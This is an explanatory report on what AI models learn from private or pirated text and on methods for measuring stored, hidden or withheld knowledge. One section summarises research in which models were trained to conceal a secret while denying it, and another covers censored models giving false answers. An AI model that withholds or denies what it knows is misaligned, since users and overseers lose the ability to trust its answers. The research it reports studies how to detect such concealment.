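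The researchers used DE-COP, a membership inference test, which checks whether a given text was in a model's training data. They divided the books into 13,962 passages of about 120 words and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write three paraphrases of each. They then gave an OpenAI model the book's name and all four versions, and asked it to pick the verbatim passage. Some models tend to pick option A whatever it contains, so they repeated each question with the options in all 24 possible orders. The share of correct picks is the passage's guess rate, which would be 25% for a model that chose at random.

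A high guess rate alone does not show that a model trained on a passage, because a good model can often tell an author's prose from a paraphrase by another model. GPT-4o had a guess rate of 78% even for books that O'Reilly published after the model's training data ended in October 2023. The researchers therefore averaged the guess rates within each book and compared earlier books, which OpenAI could have trained on, with later ones, which it presumably couldn't.

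They express the result as an AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen earlier book has a higher guess rate than a randomly chosen later one:

AUROC = (pairs in which the earlier book scores higher + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs

An AUROC of 0.5 means the model recognises earlier books no better than later ones, and 1 means every earlier book scores higher than every later one. After leaving out books from 2023 and two others, the researchers had 19 earlier and 5 later books for GPT-4o, which gives 95 pairs of one earlier and one later book. The AUROC for paywalled passages was 0.82, so the earlier book scored higher in about 78 of those pairs.

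| Model | Training data ends | Books | Guess rate, later books | AUROC, paywalled (95% range) | AUROC, free (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 24 | 78% | 0.82 (0.60–0.96) | 0.64 (0.36–0.93) |
| GPT-4o Mini | October 2023 | 24 | 57% | 0.56 (0.28–0.83) | 0.55 (0.20–0.84) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | 26 | 31% | 0.54 (0.28–0.77) | 0.64 (0.39–0.86) |

The ranges are wide because there are few books. To see how easily chance could produce such a result, the researchers shuffled the labels "earlier" and "later" 5,000 times, and got 0.82 or more for GPT-4o's paywalled passages in 1.4% of the shuffles. They ran the same check on two other models and on other sets of passages, so one striking result is a little less surprising than the 1.4% suggests. Leaving out each book in turn gave values between 0.79 and 0.87, so the finding does not depend on any single book.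 Paraphrases by two other models gave similar or higher values on a smaller sample.

Changes in how people write about software could also have produced the result, if they made older books easier for GPT-4o to pick out. GPT-4o Mini provides a partial check, because it has the same cutoff date and was tested on the same books but showed almost no recognition of the earlier ones. However, Mini is smaller, so it may retain less of its training text or miss differences in style that GPT-4o can detect. OpenAI may also have trained the two models on different text.

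The researchers also tested false, earlier cutoff dates for GPT-4o's training data. Using individual passages instead of book averages, they got AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.58 for the false dates and about 0.64 for the real one. A gradual change in writing style would probably have produced more similar values.

Some later false dates gave higher values than the real one, which led the researchers to a flaw in their sample. O'Reilly had put draft chapters of two of the five "later" books on its platform before October 2023, so OpenAI could have trained on them. One of the two, *Building Green Software*, had a guess rate as high as those of the earlier books. Removing it raised GPT-4o's AUROC for free and paywalled passages together from 0.79 to 0.86. The flaw therefore probably made GPT-4o's recognition of the books look weaker than it was, but it also leaves only three later books that could not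 have been in GPT-4o's training data, even in part.

The difference between the AUROC of 0.82 on paywalled passages and 0.64 on free ones does not show that OpenAI used paywalled text more than free text. The free passages come mostly from chapter openings, which authors write in a different style. When the researchers compared the last free passage in each chapter with the paywalled passage right after it, the free passages had the higher AUROC, 0.80 to 0.74, though this difference could be due to chance. The researchers have better evidence that GPT-4o recognised paywalled passages from earlier books more often than those from later ones.

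GPT-3.5 Turbo's lower score of 0.54 is not enough to show that OpenAI began using more private text after 2021, because GPT-4o is a more capable model with a different design and may retain more of what it trained on.

One of the researchers, Tim O'Reilly, runs the publisher, and a foundation linked to it paid for part of the work. The publisher had no licensing agreement with OpenAI at the time. A finding that OpenAI had used the books would help publishers who want to be paid, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the test with more books.

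### How the text could have reached OpenAI

In *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, OpenAI writes that it does not "intentionally gather data from sources known to be behind paywalls". Its summary for GPT-6 Astra also says that its crawler is not designed to get around paywalls. Both statements describe current practice, but OpenAI collected GPT-4o's training text in 2023 or earlier.

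Even if the statement was true then, GPT-4o could have trained on the text of paywalled books obtained from another source. Rosenblat and colleagues found all the books they tested in LibGen, a large online library of pirated books. Books3, a dataset of pirated books, is another possible source. Readers may also have quoted passages on public websites or pasted them into ChatGPT. A few scattered quotations would be unlikely to make a model recognise passages from all through a book, but the test cannot distinguish training on a complete pirated copy from training on many excerpts.

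The test also can't show how much private text OpenAI used. The passages contain about 1.6 million words, or roughly 2 million tokens. If GPT-4o trained on 10 trillion tokens, all 34 books together would be one part in 5 million. If OpenAI used these books, it is more likely to have used other paywalled books too, but estimating the total would require testing a broad sample of text.

Newer models are harder to test in this way. The guess rate for later books rose from 31% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 78% for GPT-4o, because more capable models are better at spotting paraphrases. Rosenblat and colleagues expect that once this rate passes 96%, individual familiar passages could become indistinguishable from unfamiliar ones. A result of 0.5 for a 2026 model could therefore mean either that its developer left the books out or that the model identifies every original too easily for the test to work.

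### Pirated books

Pirated books are hard to classify as public or private text because anyone can download them for free, but not lawfully. If GPT-4o learned from O'Reilly's books through LibGen, a rebuilder could get the same text in an afternoon but might have to break the law. A dataset of pirated books could also count as public under the Commission's form, which defines public datasets as those that anyone can download for free, with a warning that their contents may still be subject to other people's rights.

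Other developers have also been accused of book piracy. Authors suing Meta say it downloaded more than 81.7 terabytes of pirated books, according to a February 2025 Ars Technica report cited by Rosenblat and colleagues. The text itself may take up much less space, because pirated books often come as scanned pages, which are far larger than plain text files.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). These claims were separate from the question of whether a developer may train on copyrighted books. In June 2025, two judges in California found such training to be fair use, a legal exception to copyright, though one said that such copying would often be illegal.

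The settlement shows that free text can become very expensive. The payment is about seven times what Z.ai spent on computing for research and development in a year, so a smaller company could not easily pay a similar one. The amount does not show how useful the books were, because a settlement depends on the number of works, the possible damages and each side's chances in court. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 lists physical texts and licensed data as sources, which suggests that the company now has lawful ways to get much of the same kind of material.

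Even a million pirated books could be a small part of the training data. At 100,000 tokens each, they would total 100 billion tokens, or 1% of a 10-trillion-token collection. Books may be worth more than their share because editors have checked them and they develop a subject at length, but this can't be tested from either company's summary.

### Text and tasks made to order

Some training material has never been on the web because developers commissioned it. OpenAI reports that it and its vendors created data for a wide variety of tasks, and that experienced professionals helped make examples of "real-world knowledge work". Anthropic mentions prompts and preference data for reinforcement learning. Preference data records which of two or more answers a person or another model preferred.

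Material that professionals write for AI developers can teach models things that web pages rarely show. An accountant may publish an article about how to check accounts, but seldom publishes the client's files, the mistakes in them and each step of the correction. A professional can recreate all of these for a model to practise on, together with a grading guide. Developers pay for this work and can keep it private from the start, so that a later crawl of the web will not find it.

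Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic states in its summary how much of this material it used or what it paid, and the Commission's form does not require either figure. The cost can be large. If an expert earned $100 an hour and needed five hours to write and check each task, Microsoft AI's 265,617 programming tasks would have cost about $133 million to make by hand. Microsoft AI avoided most of this cost by building the tasks automatically from public code, but that is harder in fields such as law or accounting, where no program can test whether the work is right.

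A rebuilder can't download another company's commissioned tasks, but it can commission its own to train similar skills. At first, it won't know which tasks are worth the money. OpenAI can learn where its models fail from ChatGPT users' requests, then pay experts to address those failures. A newcomer would have to find the same weaknesses with fewer users.

### Why a share of tokens is not a share of capability

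Even if developers published the private share of their tokens, that figure would not show how much of a model's ability came from private text. Commissioned material is an extreme example. If experts wrote 100,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each, at $500 per answer, the answers would cost $50 million but total only 200 million tokens, or 0.002% of a 10-trillion-token collection.

Very small amounts of text can make a large difference late in training. DeepSeek's examples for training the models it distilled from R1 contain roughly a four-thousandth as much text as K2-Horizon's largest model was trained on before post-training, yet they brought a model with 32 billion weights close to R1 in mathematics. The examples are useful only because the model had already learned language, mathematics and much else from trillions of other tokens. Their share of the training text therefore doesn't measure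 their contribution, but they can't be credited with the whole result either.

A source's share of a collection can also differ from its share of the training tokens, because a developer may repeat the sources it considers best. The EU form measures text after filtering but before training, so it doesn't count this repetition. If 1% of a collection is private text, and the developer uses that text four times and everything else once, private text makes up 4 / (99 + 4), or 3.9%, of the training tokens.

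How much private text adds also depends on how much it overlaps with public text. A licensed news archive may contain many facts that are also in free articles and on Wikipedia, so leaving it out might barely affect the model. A small collection of unpublished engineering manuals might contain procedures that are nowhere else. As with distilled answers, a developer would have to train one model with the private text and another without it to measure what it adds.

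The effect of removing private text would depend on whether the developer replaced it with more web pages, repeated copies of the best public pages or synthetic text. The effect would also vary by task. Removing paywalled computing books might lower a model's score on questions about an obscure programming tool but leave its general reasoning unchanged.

Such comparisons are expensive but possible at large scale, as Microsoft AI's test of two text mixtures showed. Cheaper tests with small models could mislead here too, because those models may be unable to store the rare facts in a specialist archive. The archive could then seem worthless in the test and still improve a frontier model.

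## Facts that models store but do not state

Even a complete list of a model's training text would not show which facts the model can supply. A model may answer a question wrongly and still correctly complete a sentence that contains the same fact. Some researchers conclude that models store more facts than their answers reveal. If so, a model's answers understate what it learned from its training text, including any private text.

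### How researchers measure hidden knowledge

A single answer is weak evidence of what a model has stored, because the model may have guessed correctly or happened to pick an unlikely wrong answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore look at how well a model separates right answers from wrong ones. They collect many possible answers to a question, give each one a score, and compare every right answer with every wrong one. They define knowledge of the question as

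K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

K is 1 if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and about 0.5 if the scores are random. It depends on whether the scores are external or internal. An external score uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to its output. An internal score can also use the hidden state, the long list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by more than chance would explain.

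The researchers chose three external scores, since nobody can try them all. The first is the probability that the model would generate the answer, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The second adjusts that probability for length, because long answers otherwise look unlikely. The third is the probability that the model outputs "yes" when shown a proposed answer and asked whether it is correct.

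Their internal score comes from a linear classifier, often called a probe. It takes the hidden state h after the model has processed the question and a proposed answer, and calculates

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

The researchers set w and b by training the classifier on answers they had already labelled right or wrong.

Suppose the question is who wrote *The Salt Ferry*, an invented novel by an invented author, Ines Okoro. The scores here are invented too.

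| Possible answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | Probability of rating it correct | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Marsh | No | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| David Lunt | No | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Ines Okoro | Yes | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Peter Vale | No | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| I. Okoro | Yes | 0.0004 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| **K** | | 1/6 | 3/6 | 6/6 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the three wrong ones gives six pairs. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of writing them puts only one pair in the right order, with Ines Okoro above Peter Vale. If all the names have the same number of tokens, adjusting for length doesn't change the ranking. The best external K is therefore 0.5, and the classifier's K of 1 is 100% higher. But someone who asked this model the question would usually get "Helen Marsh".

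A classifier can achieve a perfect K even if it scores a right answer only slightly above a wrong one. In one example from the study, the researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts. The best external K was 0.625, while the classifier ranked every pair correctly. But it scored the right answer "Volvo" at only 0.080, compared with 0.065 for "BMW Group".

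### The gap in three small models

Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on about 1,700 questions from Wikidata, a public database. The questions asked who a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, or who wrote a book. The researchers chose these subjects because the answers are hard to guess and easy to grade.

For each question, the researchers took the model's most likely answer and 1,000 random samples. A larger model from another family judged which answers were right. For 64% of the questions, the samples did not include the reference answer from the database, so the researchers added it.

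The classifier beat all three external scores for every model and every kind of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than the best external one, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. These differences are relative, so a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70 is a gap of 40%, and it does not mean that the model stores 40% more facts.

The size of the gap also depends on which external scores the researchers tried. Asking the model to rate an answer always worked better than using the probability that it would write the answer. Without those ratings, Llama's gap would have been much larger. A better way of asking the model might narrow the gap further, and a better internal score might widen it.

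For 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Most surprisingly, for 9% of all questions, the classifier ranked the reference answer above every wrong answer even though the model had not produced it once. The share was 7.2% under a stricter count, which also required the model to give the reference answer a probability below 1%.

A model that fails to give an answer in 1,000 attempts may still be able to give it. If it gives the answer once in 1,000 attempts on average, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 attempts will all miss it. But a user who asks only once or twice is very unlikely to get the answer.

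The researchers also tried to use hidden knowledge to improve the models' answers. The models' most likely answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Using the classifier to choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. Adding the reference answer to the samples whenever it was missing raised it to 32.0%, but this requires already having the answer.

### What the classifier may have learned instead

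A classifier can score well without reading a fact from the model. The 2025 survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* describes an experiment by Hewitt and Liang in which such classifiers did about as well on random inputs as on a language model's internal states, because they had fitted their training data. Hewitt and Liang recommended classifiers too simple to memorise the task. Gekhman and colleagues used a linear classifier and removed overlapping facts from its 2,000 training questions, so it could not have learned the test answers directly.

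The classifier may still have learned partly to prefer answers that look like tidy names. For each training question, the right answer was the model's own most likely answer and matched the database's wording exactly, while the wrong answer was a random sample, drawn with a setting that makes unusual text more common. A preference for tidy names would help the classifier pick out the reference answers that the researchers added from the same database. Training a second classifier on only the text of the questions and answers could test this, but Gekhman and colleagues compare theirs only with the model's own probabilities.

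*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. When models wrote logical conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the hidden states did. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot. Wrong names are harder to spot, so the problem may be smaller in *Inside-Out*.

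Their main experiment challenges a different argument for hidden knowledge. They asked a model with 0.6 billion weights whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half of the conclusions did, but the model answered yes every time. A classifier on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. The difference between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" gave an AUROC of 0.89. This difference was usually higher for valid conclusions, but it was always above the cut-off for "yes". Moving the cut-off raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with 8 billion weights, the classifier's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than that of the output scores.

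Most of what looked hidden was therefore already in the output probabilities. This is a problem for studies that compare a classifier only with a model's final answers. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), for example, finds that classifiers on hidden states choose the right option more often than the models do. It is less of a problem for *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on the order of the scores. Adding the same amount to every score does not change that order, so a badly placed cut-off cannot explain the 40% gap.

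A classifier might also detect how easy a question is, which has little to do with what one particular model has stored. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this by predicting from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. Classifiers that used another model's hidden states usually did about as well as those that used the model's own. Models tend to get the same questions right and wrong, agreeing on about 80% of the factual ones. On the questions where two models differed, a model's own hidden states gave an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. This suggests that hidden states carry some information about a particular model's memory, but the effect is modest.

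Even that information may reflect recall more than truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) finds that a model's internal processing looks nearly the same when the model recalls a true fact and when it produces a false claim from strong associations, such as confusing the Volvo bus with the BMW engine. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that classifiers trained to detect correct answers on one task often fail on others, so they are unlikely to work as general truth detectors. *Inside-Out* trained and tested its classifier on the same four kinds of question.

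These studies support the claim that small models store some facts they rarely state in their answers, but the 40% figure may include patterns that the classifier learned from its examples. Outsiders cannot run this test on closed models such as GPT-5 because it requires access to the models' hidden states.

### Facts that need the right context

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that uses only a model's answers and applies it to 13 models, including closed models from OpenAI and Google and open-weight models from Google's Gemma 3 family. The title refers to two reasons for a wrong answer. The model may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but failed to retrieve it.

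The facts come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and web searches, the researchers turned these into about 2,200 facts with ten questions each. They removed faulty ones by hand, leaving 2,150. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again.

To test whether a model has encoded this fact, the researchers give it the Wikipedia text up to Paterson's name. In one task the model continues the text, and in the other it answers a question about the missing name. It attempts each task eight times without reasoning first. The fact counts as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers on either task are correct.

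The standard for knowing a fact is stricter. The model gets four questions without the Wikipedia text. Two ask for the bassist and two ask for the band, each in a different wording. More than half of its answers must be right on all four. The researchers run this test with and without reasoning, and sort each fact into one of five profiles:

| Profile | Encoded? | Known without reasoning? | Known with reasoning? |
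|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |

The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of the facts directly and 11–12% even after reasoning. Smaller models more often had not encoded a fact at all. Encoding failures fell from 85% in the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion weights to 23% in the one with 27 billion.

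Some of the gap between "encoded" and "known" comes from the definitions. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each task and the results were independent, it would pass at least one of the two encoding tasks 99% of the time (1 − 0.1²), but all four knowledge questions only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Real results are not independent, since a model that answers one wording correctly will usually answer the other correctly too, so the true effect is smaller.

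The definitions do not explain everything, however. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when questions ran in the same direction as the Wikipedia text, and 74% when they ran in the reverse direction. Wording made no significant difference for any model.

Rare facts were also harder to retrieve. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages, close to the 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. But it directly recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

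Reasoning helped most with these weak spots. It let models trained to reason recover 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most about 20% of those they had not encoded. The questions don't require a long chain of deduction, so the researchers think reasoning mainly helps a model retrieve what it has stored. Perhaps writing down what it can recall about a band gives the model some of the context the Wikipedia paragraph would have supplied.

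Calderon and colleagues suggest that a suitable prompt might bring out the hidden knowledge found in earlier studies, without access to hidden states. This is plausible for some of the facts in *Inside-Out*, but nobody has shown it for the answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples. The models in *Inside-Out* were also much smaller than GPT-5, so they had probably not stored many of the facts at all.

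### Recognising an answer and producing it

In both studies, models did better when shown the answer. When Calderon and colleagues also asked their questions in multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. They conclude that models have stored the link in both directions but struggle to produce the answer in one of them.

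Multiple-choice questions can also contain clues. One of the reverse questions asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and Friends Again is one of the four options, so a model can rule out that option from the question alone. Picking the right option from a short list also takes less knowledge than naming the band.

The difference matters to anyone who hopes to extract unknown facts from a model. *Inside-Out*'s classifier can rank a name only after someone has proposed it. Gekhman and colleagues note that about 8.2 billion people are possible answers to a question about whom someone married. If only one wrong name in a million outscored the right one, about 8,200 wrong names would still rank above it. The test in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* likewise needs a source text that leads up to the fact and a correct answer to grade against.

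The facts in both studies came from Wikidata and Wikipedia, so neither study is evidence that models contain secret information. Anyone can look up the bassist of Love and Money, even if GPT-5 gets the name wrong. Someone rebuilding a model could download the same pages, though the new model would probably have the same trouble recalling facts from them.

### Failed recall and withholding

A model can also fail to give a fact because its developer trained it not to. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies open-weight models from Chinese developers, which often refuse to answer or give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. They occasionally answer correctly, so they have stored at least some of the facts.

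The researchers asked two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models 90 questions on 12 censored topics and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts. They chose questions that one of the models answered especially badly, so the results do not show how well it answers questions on these topics in general. Over ten attempts per question, the smaller model gave 26% of the facts. It gave 73% after further training that encouraged honesty on other subjects. That training contained nothing about the censored topics, so the additional facts must have come from what the model had already learned.

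Failed recall and withholding can produce the same wrong answer, but they occur in different patterns. Recall fails more often on obscure facts, whereas the withheld facts include some about very well-known events. Reasoning recovers many facts that a model cannot recall directly, but it did not significantly change how honest the Qwen3 models were about censored topics. Withholding also depends on the subject, so a model that can describe most events of 1989 but gives false answers about one of them probably does not have a general problem retrieving facts from that year.

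The two problems are sometimes hard to tell apart, because a model may have both with the same fact. After the honesty training, the smaller Qwen3 model still left out 27% of the facts, and the experiment does not show whether it was withholding them, could not recall them or had never learned them.

The censorship affected what users of the Chinese models would read, but the withheld facts were freely available elsewhere. The researchers took their reference facts from answers by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and checked them with a Google model.

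### Models trained to keep secrets

Other researchers have deliberately given models secrets to test whether a method can find them. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues described a model that gives hints about a secret word without ever writing it in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (May 2025). They extended this work to three groups of models in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). One group had a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction in the prompt, and the third gave advice suited to a man or a woman. The researchers trained all of them to deny or conceal the information they were using.

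A smaller language model then acted as auditor and tried to guess the secret, with help from methods that question the model or read its internal state. With the best methods, the auditor guessed the encoded instruction and the user's gender correctly more than 90% of the time. It did poorly on the secret word when it asked the model directly. The most successful methods needed only the model's text. Reading the internal state helped less, partly because a model can refuse a question without computing anything that involves the secret.

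The experiments show that a model can use a fact while denying that it knows the fact, so a deployed model's denial is weak evidence that it has not stored something. They do not show that developers have trained deployed models to do this, and they provide little evidence of how often an auditor would succeed with a deployed model. Cywiński and colleagues told the auditor what kind of secret to look for. A random guess about the user's gender would be right half the time. Each model had also learned its secret in a single short round of training. The researchers warn that a secret that emerges during a developer's long, multi-stage training may be spread more widely through the model and be harder to find.

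Facts drawn out of a model would also be hard to confirm. Cywiński and colleagues knew each secret, so they could check the auditor's guess. Someone who asked a closed model about a private contract and got a name or a price would need another source to tell whether the answer came from the training data or was made up.

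## Whether a model can hold knowledge that nobody has published

In the experiments on recall and secrecy, researchers already knew the facts they were looking for. A bolder claim is that frontier models can give correct answers that are in no public source. Some people take such an answer as a sign that the developer trained the model on secret material, and others as a sign that the model can make discoveries. The answer usually looks the same in both cases.

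### How an unpublished answer can arise

Suppose a chemist asks a model which of several catalysts will work best in a new reaction. The model names one, a laboratory test confirms the choice, and the chemist can't find the result in any publication. The model may have worked it out from published facts about similar reactions, or learned it in training from a company's private laboratory notes. The chemist may have revealed the answer in the prompt, perhaps by pasting in a colleague's draft. Or the model may have found the answer by searching a database or running a simulation.

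| Origin | Evidence for it | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The model derived it | The model reaches it from the premises alone and can also solve altered versions of the problem | A model that has memorised an answer can still write out a convincing derivation |
| Private training text | The text is in the training data, or the answer repeats its odd wording or its mistakes | Two people can make the same natural mistake |
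| The user supplied it | The model no longer gives the answer when someone asks without the hint | The choice of question can itself be a hint |
| The model looked it up | Logs show the search, and the model fails without access to the source | The model may have searched only to confirm what it had already worked out |

Dates can rule out some of these origins, since a model can't have learned from a draft written after its training data ended. An arbitrary error is better evidence of origin than a correct fact, because it usually has only one source. Mapmakers have long drawn streets that don't exist and then checked for them on competitors' maps to detect copying.

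The origins can also overlap. Some developers train on user data, so a draft that a user supplies in one conversation could become private training text for a later model. Outsiders can rarely check whether this has happened, because only the developer can search the training data and the logs.

### Undiscovered public knowledge

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, described how published facts can imply something that nobody has noticed, which he called "undiscovered public knowledge". His best-known example concerns Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold or stress narrows small blood vessels, turning the fingers and toes white and numb. Some medical papers reported that patients with Raynaud's tend to have thick blood, platelets that clump easily and blood vessels that tighten too readily. Nutrition papers reported that fish oil thins the blood, reduces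 clumping and makes vessels less likely to tighten. The two groups of researchers hardly cited each other. Swanson combined their findings and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

The inference is that if A changes B, and B contributes to C, then A may change C. This is uncertain because fish oil might thin the blood too little to matter, or the thick blood might be a result of the disease and not a cause. A small trial by DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah in 1989 found that fish oil delayed attacks in patients with Raynaud's alone, but not in those who also had another disease. The published papers therefore contained a good hypothesis, but an experiment was needed to find out which patients it was true for.

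Connections like this stay hidden because there are so many possible pairs of papers. Among n papers there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is about 500,000 for a thousand papers and 500 billion for a million. A specialist reads a tiny part of one field, whereas a frontier model has trained on text from nearly all of them. That gives the model an advantage at finding such links, although it may never connect two papers it has trained on.

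Swanson also included published claims that another published result contradicts, if nobody has noticed the contradiction. The inconsistencies that Moonshot says Kimi K3 found in astrophysics formulas may be an example.

### Mathematical results of 2026 that were in no source

Mathematics offers clearer evidence than medicine because anyone with the training can check a proof without running an experiment. AI models settled several well-known open problems in 2026, two of which are fairly easy to state.

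The first comes from a question that Paul Erdős asked in 1946. Place n points on a flat surface and count the pairs that are exactly one unit apart. A square grid with k points on each side has 2k(k − 1) such pairs, so 100 points give 180. Erdős found arrangements that do somewhat better than this, and conjectured that none does much better. In its usual form, the conjecture is that for any ε > 0, however small, the number of pairs stays below

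n^(1 + ε)

once n is large enough. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved it, and The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. Disproving the conjecture means showing that, for some fixed ε, there are arrangements of more and more points that do not stay below this limit.

The answer "no" matters because most mathematicians who wrote about the conjecture expected it to be true. A model that only repeated the prevailing view in its training text would have given the opposite answer.

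The other problem, the Jacobian conjecture, dates from 1939. It concerns rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, the rule

(x, y) → (x + y², y)

can be undone by a rule of the same kind, (x, y) → (x − y², y). Mathematicians calculate a quantity called the Jacobian determinant, which measures how much a rule stretches or shrinks space near each point. In this example it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that whenever the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another rule of this kind can undo the first. By July 2026 a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that this is false for lists of three or more numbers.

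Checking such a counterexample takes two short calculations. One shows that the determinant is constant, and the other shows that two different inputs give the same output, so the input can't be recovered from the output. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. A lucky guess or a blind search is therefore a poor explanation of how it was found.

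Frontier models probably derived most of these results, sometimes with ideas from the people using them, so they can do more than return stored text. Any single result could in principle have been copied from unpublished notes, but a mathematician who had refuted a famous conjecture would have had a strong reason to publish, and the Jacobian counterexample would have taken little time to write up. The number of results also counts against copying. According to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, AI agents are solving several Erdős problems a month that had been open for decades. Unpublished notes might contain one forgotten solution, but they are unlikely to contain so many.

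This is fairly good news for someone rebuilding such a model. The counterexample did not have to be in Fable's training data for Fable to find it, so a new model that reasoned as well could find similar results without access to any secret text. The rebuilder would still have to reach that level of reasoning.

### Whether a consequence of public facts is already public

The Jacobian counterexample was public all along in the sense that it follows from the ordinary rules of algebra. That sense is too broad to be useful, because it would also make every theorem that anyone will ever prove public already.

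Anyone can work out that 8,051 is 83 × 97. For encryption, websites publish numbers with more than 600 digits, each the product of two secret primes. The encryption is secure because nobody can calculate those primes in a reasonable time. It would be odd to call them public knowledge, even though the published number completely determines them.

It is more practical to judge how public a conclusion is by how much work it takes to derive it from public facts. Swanson's hypothesis took little reasoning once someone had both sets of papers, and the hard part was knowing which papers to combine. Mathematicians had known Erdős's conjecture for 80 years but had no such shortcut to disproving it. A conclusion can also become more public over time. Once a company sells access to a model that can derive it in an afternoon, many more people can get it, even if nothing new is published.

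### The dispute over a CRISPR-like system

The origin of a result is much harder to identify when someone had already reached it privately. On September 23, 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that Claude had found an unknown system in viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Within days, a researcher in Copenhagen replied that he had found the system first and had discussed it with Claude.

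CRISPR is a natural defence bacteria use against viruses. It includes a stretch of DNA in which a short sequence repeats at regular intervals. The cell copies the pieces between the repeats into short RNA molecules, which guide an enzyme to matching DNA. Biologists first noticed CRISPR as an odd repeating pattern and later turned it into a tool for editing genes, so a new pattern of this kind attracts attention.

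Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to look for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the company's technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes a survey of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. Nearly 950 agents running Claude Mythos 5 worked for 21 hours and used more than 210 million tokens, according to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*. The agents gathered more than 200,000 of the enzymes, picked out about 3,500 candidates and wrote reports on 20.

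One agent loaded the DNA next to an unusual group of these enzymes and read it directly as a string of the letters A, C, G and T. It called the stretch "spectacular" because it saw a repeating array. The array has between 3 and 21 repeats, with gaps of 120 to 220 letters, compared with about 30 in CRISPR. Anthropic called the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. Biologists already knew the enzyme. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that the array and a neighbouring protein of unknown function were new.

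Nobody yet knows what ART does. SMARTmania notes that the genes for CRISPR's cutting proteins are missing and that Anthropic has not shown that the enzyme is active. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results interesting but preliminary.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre had recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen. He says he first found these enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified their accompanying RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement, according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*. He had worked with Claude for three years and uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of manuscripts about the enzymes. He told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding" as his.

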